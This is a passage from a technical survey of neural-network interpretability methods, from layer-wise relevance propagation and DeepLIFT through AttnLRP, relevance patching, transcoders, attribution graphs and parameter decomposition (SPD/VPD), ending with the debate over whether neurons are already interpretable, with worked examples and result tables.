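Here Pj and Nj are the total sizes of neuron j's positive and negative contributions, including its bias, and α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs in the example get 20 and −10. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the first input gets all 10.

### Gradient times input

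Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a way to decompose nonlinear classifiers without a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slopes. But on a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out, citing several earlier proofs.

Suppose the relevance of every neuron j in a layer is aj·gj, where gj is the gradient of the output with respect to its activation. An active ReLU neuron has aj = zj, so aj cancels the zj in the denominator, while inactive neurons have zero relevance and contribute nothing. The relevance of neuron i in the layer below is therefore ai times the sum of wij·gj over the active neurons, and that sum is the gradient for neuron i. Since relevance equals activation times gradient at the output, by induction it does so at every earlier layer.

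The basic rule therefore has the same faults as the gradient. Both generators score 0 at (1, 1), because both slopes are 0 there. The scores can also jump, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, its score is 0. At 10.1, the neuron outputs only 0.1, but the input scores 10.1 and the bias scores −10.

Their own method, DeepLIFT, instead decomposes the change in output relative to a reference input. For each nonlinear step, it divides the change in output by the change in input, then multiplies these ratios back through the network as backpropagation does with slopes. With a reference of 0, the input of 10.1 gets a score of 0.1. DeepLIFT still needs only one backward pass, and it handles flat regions because the ratio can be nonzero where the slope is zero.

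This version, the Rescale rule, can still give no credit to an input that the output depends on. Suppose a machine's output is the smaller of two supplies, 3 and 2, computed as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The Rescale rule gives the smaller supply all the credit and the larger one none. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats increases and decreases separately and averages over the order in which they are added. It gives each supply a credit of 1, which is also its Shapley value.

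Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018 for recurrent language models, works forwards through the network. It splits every activation into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. Weighted sums keep the two parts separate, but nonlinear steps mix them, so the method needs a rule for dividing the result. If a ReLU receives 2 from the phrase and −1 from the rest, averaging each part's effect over the two orders of adding them assigns 1.5 to the phrase and −0.5 to the rest, which sum to the correct output of 1. The method scores a phrase as a whole, so it can capture the joint effect of the words in "not good", but each new phrase requires another run.

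### The generators in two networks

Two small networks compute the generator function for all inputs of zero or more:

A = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network A starts from full power and subtracts the shortfall. Network B adds up the supply and subtracts the surplus.

At (1, 1), the hidden neuron in A outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias, which receives all the relevance. In B, the supply neuron outputs 2 and the surplus neuron outputs 1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The basic rule passes 1 from the supply neuron to each generator. From the surplus neuron, it passes −1 to each generator and +1 to that neuron's bias. Each generator ends with a relevance of 0, and the bias receives all the relevance.

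If we count only positive contributions in the hidden layer, nothing changes in A, because the silent neuron has no relevance to pass on. In B, the surplus neuron's negative bias is excluded, so the neuron passes its relevance of −1 to the generators as −0.5 each, and each generator ends with 0.5.

| Rule | Generator scores in A | Generator scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
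| Positive contributions only, in the hidden layer | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), reference (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The middle row violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom when they proposed Integrated Gradients. If the scores are supposed to describe how the output depends on the input, at least one of the two answers in that row must be wrong. If they are supposed to describe the steps of the computation, different scores could be correct, since A and B take different steps.

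The second defence is partly right about A, because the 1 does come from a constant and the generators act only by keeping the shortfall neuron silent. But the machine runs because that neuron is silent, and LRP assigns the generators no relevance for this, since a silent neuron has no relevance to pass on.

A harder test is program B from the discussion of faithfulness, which uses the main generator first and the backup only for the shortfall. A network can compute it as 1 − u + x2 − ReLU(x2 − u), where u = ReLU(1 − x1) is the shortfall. At (1, 1), an explanation that followed the program's steps would give the main generator all the credit, but both LRP rules give each generator 0, and DeepLIFT gives each 0.5. So the scores depend on the implementation but don't reliably describe it. They seem to depend mostly on where the constants enter the sum.

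### What attention and normalisation break

Transformers contain two kinds of step that the original rules don't cover. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values (the information that the head moves between positions). For a product a·b, gradient times input assigns a·b to each factor, which doubles the total. Layer normalisation is the second kind of step. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient times input gives them a total relevance of nearly zero.

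*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these two steps as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its remedy, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. Both steps then become weighted sums, which the basic rule can handle.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this ignores how the network chose its attention weights. A word that matters only because it directs a head's attention elsewhere would get no credit for doing so. Their method adds rules for the missing steps:

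- **Products:** each factor gets half of the relevance.
- **Softmax:** score i gets xi·(Ri − si·ΣR), where xi is the score before softmax, si the weight after it, and ΣR the total relevance of the weights. A bias term absorbs the rest.
- **Normalisation:** relevance passes straight through, which is equivalent to CP-LRP's constant divisor.

The scores were tested by removing tokens or image patches in order of relevance. The table gives the area between the curves for removing the least relevant parts first and the most relevant parts first, so higher is better.

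| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

For the vision transformer, most of AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions to reduce noise, rather than from the new attention rules. Adding the γ-rule to CP-LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. For the language model, which didn't need the γ-rule, the attention rules are a more likely cause of the improvement. Outside text and images, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of relevance and found that LRP scored highest on every architecture tested.

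The rule for products makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computing it as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. A factor gets more credit just for entering the calculation later, so it is hard to argue that the scores track the mechanism. In two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, the scores correlated at only 0.79.

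You et al. also compared both methods' scores with the effect of removing each word from the input of BERT, an older language model. On short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's scores correlated with these effects at 0.52 and AttnLRP's at 0.22. On full-length reviews the correlations were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25). They attribute the gap on short sentences to AttnLRP's softmax rule, and the earlier example of a head with scores of 10 and 0 supports this explanation. If the first attention weight has a relevance of 1, the rule passes only about 0.0005 to the score of 10 and leaves nearly all the rest in the bias term, even though changing that score to 0 would cut the weight in half. Still, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences when they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, so the ranking depends on the test.

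### Later repairs

*Revisiting LRP* found that earlier methods also lost the relevance that belongs to positional encoding, because they ignored this part of the transformer, which represents word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new models by running its rules on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend LRP to vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. They sort every operation into four types, each with a rule that conserves relevance. When they applied AttnLRP's rules to five such models and used plain gradients where no rule existed, the relevance either fell to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grew several times too large. The best practical argument for conservation is that checking the total relevance would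 have caught these failures, even though the heat maps still highlighted the right object.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network, one for positive influence and one for negative. The αβ-rule is one equilibrium of this game. This formulation keeps a distribution over whole routes, which a heat map only summarizes. The paper follows CP-LRP in keeping attention weights fixed.

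### Do these methods escape linearisation?

The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) mostly do not avoid local linear approximation. Achtibat and colleagues derive theirs by approximating each operation with a linear function, in a part of their paper titled "Decomposition through linearization". *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a version of AttnLRP as the input times a gradient with altered slopes, in one backward pass. LRP replaces one linear approximation of the whole network with many small ones, so researchers can choose the slope at each step. That slope can be much better than the gradient's, but applying the rules never tests how the network responds to a different input. Holding the attention weights fixed simplifies the model being explained even further, by removing one of its main nonlinear steps.

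DeepLIFT partly avoids local linear approximation because it compares two real runs of the network. The method in *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) also partly avoids it. *LIG* applies Integrated Gradients to a whole attention block or a whole block of ordinary layers, recomputing the attention weights at each point on the path from the baseline. Each block's scores add up to the length of the change in its output, rather than to a share of any logit. *LIG* then links blocks by multiplying their normalised scores, so the links are linear even though the scores inside each block are not. Its results on BERT depended heavily on the baseline chosen for attention.

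### Conservation without faithfulness

Scores can satisfy conservation and still fail to account for the output, as the generator example shows. Achtibat and colleagues mention that conservation can be enforced strictly by sharing each bias's relevance equally among the inputs. Suppose we add a warning lamp to the machine as a third input with weights of zero, and apply the basic rule with this bias sharing. The scores for the two generators and the lamp are then 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in network A, and 1/3 each in network B. The scores add up to exactly 1 in both networks, even though the lamp receives a nonzero score and has no effect on the output.

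Sixt and colleagues found a more serious failure in deep networks, where explanations for different classes can become nearly identical if a rule counts only positive contributions. Under such a rule, each layer mixes the relevance it receives using shares that are never negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. All the relevance starts on the first neuron for class 1 and on the second for class 2. One layer down, the relevance is (0.7, 0.3) for class 1 and (0.4, 0.6) for class 2. Five layers down, it is (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the two explanations are almost the same even though the total is 1 at every layer.

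Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of such matrices converge in this way under fairly mild conditions. After convergence, the later layers can change only the heat map's scale, not its pattern, even though those layers determine the class. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the positive-only rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of both animals. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because the standard test images contain a single object.

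The same thing happened with most of the other modified rules they tested, including the αβ-rule with the popular setting α = 2 and β = 1. Using the basic rule for the last few layers and the αβ-rule below them helped only with the coarse pattern. The exceptions were the basic rule, which is gradient times input, and DeepLIFT. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

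*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps represent the input information used in the decision, not a score for each input. They may be valid as pictures of that information, but a map that barely depends on the class can't explain why the network chose one class over another. *Playing the Network Backward* offers some hope of recovering the lost information, since its distributions over routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the heat maps looked alike.

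The theorem doesn't apply to every form of LRP. For language models, AttnLRP's ordinary layers use a version of the basic rule, which keeps negative relevance. For vision transformers, it uses the γ-rule, which is closer to the case the theorem covers because it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. Achtibat and colleagues say that tuning γ remains crucial.

### Relevance patching

The best evidence for LRP's rules comes from relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which makes little use of conservation. Like attribution patching, it estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by a slope, but it takes the slope from LRP. The two methods require the same amount of computation.

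The test used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, with the two names swapped in each pair, and compared each method's estimates with the effects of real patches. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, no better than guessing, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

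| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP gained least over attribution patching on attention outputs, and on GPT-2 Small it did slightly worse there. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no rules for attention and suggest choosing them more carefully. There was also little room to improve, because attribution patching already reached 0.88 or more on attention outputs in six of the eight models tested. The Qwen2-7B results are more worrying, because RelP beat attribution patching everywhere in that model but never got above 0.622, and the reason isn't clear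 from the experiments.

Two of RelP's rules probably account for most of the improvement. One holds the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. Suppose normalisation scales a pair of numbers to length 1, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The true change is −1 in the first number and +1 in the second. The gradient predicts 0 and +1, because rescaling would undo a small change in the first number alone. Holding the divisor fixed gives exactly the true change. This prediction would be wrong if the patch changed the length, but swapping two names in a sentence probably changes the length very little.

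The other rule concerns smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds that factor fixed. At z = −0.75, GELU is near its minimum, so its slope is almost 0, but the factor is 0.23. Patching z from −0.75 to 2 raises GELU's output by 2.12. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.002. RelP's rule predicts 0.62, which is still much too low but large enough to show that the patch has a substantial effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied their rules together, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

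Conservation probably doesn't explain the gain. The estimates were often excellent without a rule for attention, even though nothing then ensures that relevance is conserved through the attention layers. The positive-only rule conserves relevance perfectly, but the relevance it assigns stops reflecting the class being explained. The gain seems to depend on whether the slopes suit the size and kind of change that the researcher wants to predict.

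A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since estimates that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly with them. Such errors matter less for finding circuits, which mainly requires the right ranking. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, using much less computation.

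RelP's estimate is still linear in the patch. With ReLU neurons, RelP's activation rule reduces to the ordinary gradient. So for the generators at (1, 1) in either network A or network B, RelP predicts that switching both off would change nothing.

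## Decomposing the network into simpler mechanisms

Layer-by-layer methods divide one output into scores without breaking the network into simpler parts. A neuron with a high score may respond to several unrelated things, and researchers can't tell from the score what the neuron does or how it will behave on the next input. Decomposing the network means finding parts that each do something simple, so that researchers can study them separately and reuse what they learn on other inputs. Some methods look for these parts in the activations and others in the weights. Since October 2026, researchers have also argued over whether neurons are already simple enough to make this search unnecessary.

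### Features in the activations

Researchers usually look beyond individual neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is hard to interpret alone. But if only one feature is present at a time, the direction of the two neurons' activations still identifies it.

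A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It rewrites a list of activations a as

a ≈ b + f1·d1 + … + fm·dm

where b is a constant, d1 to dm are the learned directions, and the strengths f1 to fm are zero or positive. There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training favours a small error and few active features, so most strengths are zero on any one input. In the example, the activations (2, 0) become a strength of 2 for the first feature and 0 for the others.

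An autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a large set of sparsely active features, so researchers can run it in place of the layer. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

These substitutes lose much of the network's ability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features that researchers inserted at a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training computation. The features also do not always help in practice. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts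 in language models.

A substitute can also match the outputs by the wrong steps. Suppose we train a transcoder to replace the hidden layer of the generator network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), using only inputs in which each generator is fully on or off. It could learn

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The transcoder gives the right power in all four cases. With both generators on, only its first feature is active, so it appears to show that the main generator supplied all the power, when the network actually adds the two supplies. When both generators run at half power, the network outputs 1 but the transcoder outputs 0.5.

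Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this risk to the form of the replacement. A transcoder has more units than the layer it replaces, and sometimes a different kind of unit, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. It can also split one general feature into many narrow ones as its dictionary grows. In the extreme case, it could memorise the training data with one feature per example.

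### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a language model reaches an answer. They built a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for all the ordinary layers. The largest version for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's answers directly, so they built a separate, corrected version for each prompt:

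1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps.
2. Hold these numbers fixed in the replacement model.
3. At every layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong.

The corrected version has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is also linear between features, because the steps that mixed them nonlinearly are now constants. Each arrow in the attribution graph has the value

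arrow from s to t = (activation of s) · (total weight of the direct paths from s to t)

If a "France" feature has an activation of 3 and the paths to another feature have a total weight of 0.5, the arrow between them has a value of 1.5. Doubling the first feature's activation would double its contribution to the second. In the real model, doubling it might also change where an attention head attends or rescale the other activations.

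So the explanation again relies on linear approximation, although the features came from a nonlinear model. The graph can trace information through an attention head, but it can't explain why the head attended to a particular word, because the attention weights are fixed in advance. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention layers but did not find a way to break those layers into parts that span several heads.

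The error terms create a different problem. If a layer adds 5 to a logit and the transcoder's features account for 3, the graph includes an error node worth 2. The total is exact, but the error node has no inputs, so nobody can trace the 2 further back. An exact total therefore doesn't show how much of the computation the features explain, just as Steerling-8B's remainder made its concept sums exact by definition. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph.

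### From activations to weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that, alone or in any combination, still run in the original architecture. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. They split a network's parameters into components that are each as large as the whole network and add up to the original parameters. For each input, they used gradients to estimate each component's importance, kept a fixed number of the most important components, and trained those to reproduce the network's output on their own.

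*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in this procedure: it needs a lot of memory, it works only for a narrow range of settings, and it relies on gradients, which are often poor estimates of what a component does. Researchers also have to choose the number of active components in advance, which they would rarely know for a real network.

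Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) divides each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Each part takes the component of the incoming activations along one direction, v, and outputs another direction, u, scaled by that amount. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its rank-one parts needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

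SPD also replaces gradients with ablation as the test of importance. A part is unimportant on an input if weakening it by any amount leaves the output the same. A second network predicts the importance g of each part, from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training rewards the ablated network for matching the original output, and penalises high values of g so that the second network can't simply mark everything as important.

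On small networks with known mechanisms, SPD recovered the right ones, including in two cases where the earlier method struggled.

### Four requirements

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD, extends SPD to a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues want its parts to meet four requirements.

- **The parts add up to the weights.** A leftover matrix makes this exactly true. Training keeps the leftover small and always treats it as unimportant, so that it can't hide useful computation.
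- **Few parts are important on each input.** As in SPD, the penalty on g encourages this.
- **The parts are mechanistically faithful.** Every set that includes the important parts must reproduce the output, whichever unimportant parts it also includes.
- **Each part is simple.** It must be rank-one, and training also penalises parts that are important often.

The last penalty is necessary because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. The penalty for a part that is important at n positions in a batch is proportional to n·log2(1 + n). This is about 284 for one part with 50 positions but about 235 in total for two parts with 25 positions each, so the penalty encourages training to separate the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

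### Why the ablations are adversarial

A decomposition could reproduce the network's output with only its important parts switched on and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one part for every training example, with weights chosen to give the right output on that example. If each part counted as important only on its own example, every output would match, but the parts would amount to a lookup table. Allowing the other parts to stay switched on rules this out, because they would interfere with the output.

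The generator network shows why the choice of ablations matters too. Suppose its three parts are the main generator's weight, the backup's weight and the output weight, and leave the constants alone, as SPD does. With ablation strengths m1, m2 and m3, the output at (1, 1) is

1 − m3 · ReLU(1 − m1 − m2)

Suppose a decomposition marks all three parts as unimportant. This is consistent with their gradients, which are all zero. Removing all three parts together also seems to confirm it, because the remaining constant gives the correct output of 1.

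| Ablation | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all three parts | 1 | 0 |
| Weaken each part at random | 0.92 on average | 0.08 on average |
| Remove both generators' weights, keep the output weight | 0 | 1 |

Random ablation detects a small error where the worst ablation detects a complete failure. Marking either generator's weight as important fixes this, because the output then stays at 1 whatever happens to the other parts. Like a search for a minimal sufficient set, the method still has to choose between two equally good answers.

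VPD follows gradients to search for ablations that cause large errors. This is safer than using gradients to score parts, because VPD runs the network with each ablation it tries. The search can miss the worst ablation, but the errors it finds are real. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they found ablations that made the network predict worse than random guessing.

An unrestricted search over ablation settings would be too strict. If many inactive mechanisms each contribute a little noise, the contributions normally almost cancel, but a search could remove only the negative ones and produce a large error from mechanisms that the network barely uses. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same ablation settings on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in a single text. They have not settled how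 much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

### Results on a small language model

VPD decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever measurably important. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

The table gives the model's average prediction error (its loss) with different parts left in place. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the unmodified model needed to reach the same loss.

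| Parts in place, without the leftover | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important parts | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts nearly add up to the original model, but the important ones alone recover much less of its ability. They also fail the adversarial test if the search is long enough. The KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some robustness to noise may be unreasonable to expect, but Bushnaq and colleagues think substantially better results are possible.

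Another drawback is the need for a network that predicts importance. Based on its published dimensions, this network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Its predictions can be tested by ablation, so they needn't be taken on trust, but they don't explain why a given part matters on one input and not another.

#### Comparison with transcoders

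When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the ordinary layers of the model at once, VPD achieved a better trade-off between few active parts and low loss than transcoders trained in the usual way. This comparison favoured VPD because it is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output separately. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better.

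A different advantage remained. Transcoders can receive clean inputs from the original model or inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders, and a good copy of each layer should work with both. The table shows how much the loss rose.

| Method | Same setting as in training | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
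| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors, which lowered the loss without copying the layers. This test is better evidence for VPD than the original comparison because it checks whether the parts perform the same function under different conditions.

VPD also avoided splitting features. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as its capacity increased eightfold, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size.

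But VPD did not find the same parts every time. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from different random starting points, the closest matches between parts' directions across runs had an average similarity of about 0.5. On this scale, identical directions score 1 and unrelated starting directions score 0.13. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This would fit Méloux and colleagues' finding that several algorithms can pass the causal tests for one network. Repeated runs therefore can't confirm that any one set of parts is correct.

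#### Mechanisms spread across heads

VPD can divide attention layers as well as ordinary ones. Most transformers have attention heads that focus on the previous word, and researchers usually study these heads one at a time. In this model, two parts in the second layer produced much of the attention to recent words across several heads. Removing one of them sharply reduced that attention, while removing most other parts of the same matrix barely changed it. Studying only the best-known "previous-token head" would have missed the mechanism's effect on other heads.

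### Gradients return in the connections

To explain a prediction, one also needs to know how the parts affect each other. For this, Bushnaq and colleagues go back to gradients:

arrow from part s to part t = (slope of t's activation with respect to s's) · (activation of s) · (importance of s)

They block gradients through all the other parts so that the slope measures only direct effects. The evidence for the arrows is therefore a local linear approximation, even though the evidence for the parts comes from ablation. In the generator network at (1, 1), the arrow from either generator's weight to the output weight is zero because the hidden neuron between them is off. Ablation could therefore mark a part as essential even when no arrow leads from it.

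In one test prompt, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest parts that could produce this prediction even when an adversarial search chose which other parts to restore, which left a graph of 150 parts. To check whether the adversarial search was necessary, they then looked for the fewest parts that could produce the prediction with everything else removed. Six were enough, and their roles were easy to understand. Four carried the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two responded to the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. But with only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.90, well above the full model's 0.59.

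The explanation using six parts was badly incomplete, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search restored some of the other parts. Those parts included mechanisms that favour different words, and the six parts could not suppress them. The graph of 150 parts gave a probability of 0.44 in the adversarial test, which was still below the real model's. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the full graph.

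Much of the research on circuits finds a small set of components by removing the rest in one fixed way, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect many of those circuits to have the same weakness. That is plausible, though they tested it only on this model and a few prompts. In another example, removing a group of attention parts from the real model lowered its probability of closing a bracket from 0.55 to 0.015. When all the parts outside the graph had already been removed, removing the same group left the probability at almost 1, so an ordinary test would have judged those parts irrelevant.

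They also warn that explanations of attribution graphs "are not explanations of computational graphs". An attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. They say their account of the model's behaviour is therefore incomplete. A full explanation would describe how the parts combine at each nonlinear step, and they have only preliminary results on that.

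### A hand edit

If the parts are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads from and changed the direction it writes to, so that the part strongly favoured the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

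Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The edit shows that researchers can use a part's description to change the model without training it, though the team calls the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, and most behaviour may not be so neatly separated.

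### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are, so researchers can study a network without training a second model to untangle it. Cammarata had helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition, and works at Goodfire, as do several of VPD's developers.

Part of Cammarata's argument is that researchers misread that evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

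He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. This is good evidence that neurons can be hard to interpret because of poor design rather than a shortage of neurons, but it doesn't establish that language models have the same design advantages.

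For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls each side a pole.

| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related uses | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models and tools have changed since then, but so has the standard for calling a neuron interpretable. Cammarata says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. He explains many apparently mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends to neighbouring uses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Watching this happen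 during training is more convincing than finding a connection afterwards, because with enough imagination one can connect almost any two uses.

The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports it more firmly by testing whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a second language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a harder test was to predict the neuron's activation word by word. Replacing a strongly active neuron's activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

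#### Replies and further evidence

Some critics think the essay promises too much. According to the same news report, which draws on MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That could be true even if many neurons have clear labels, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain how they work together.

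The number of neurons involved is a more specific problem. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

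| Model family | Size | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, an explanation with 286,000 of them would be too long to read. This length doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, and inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90% figure. Explaining a particular behaviour may also take far fewer neurons than making a full prediction. According to the same post, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

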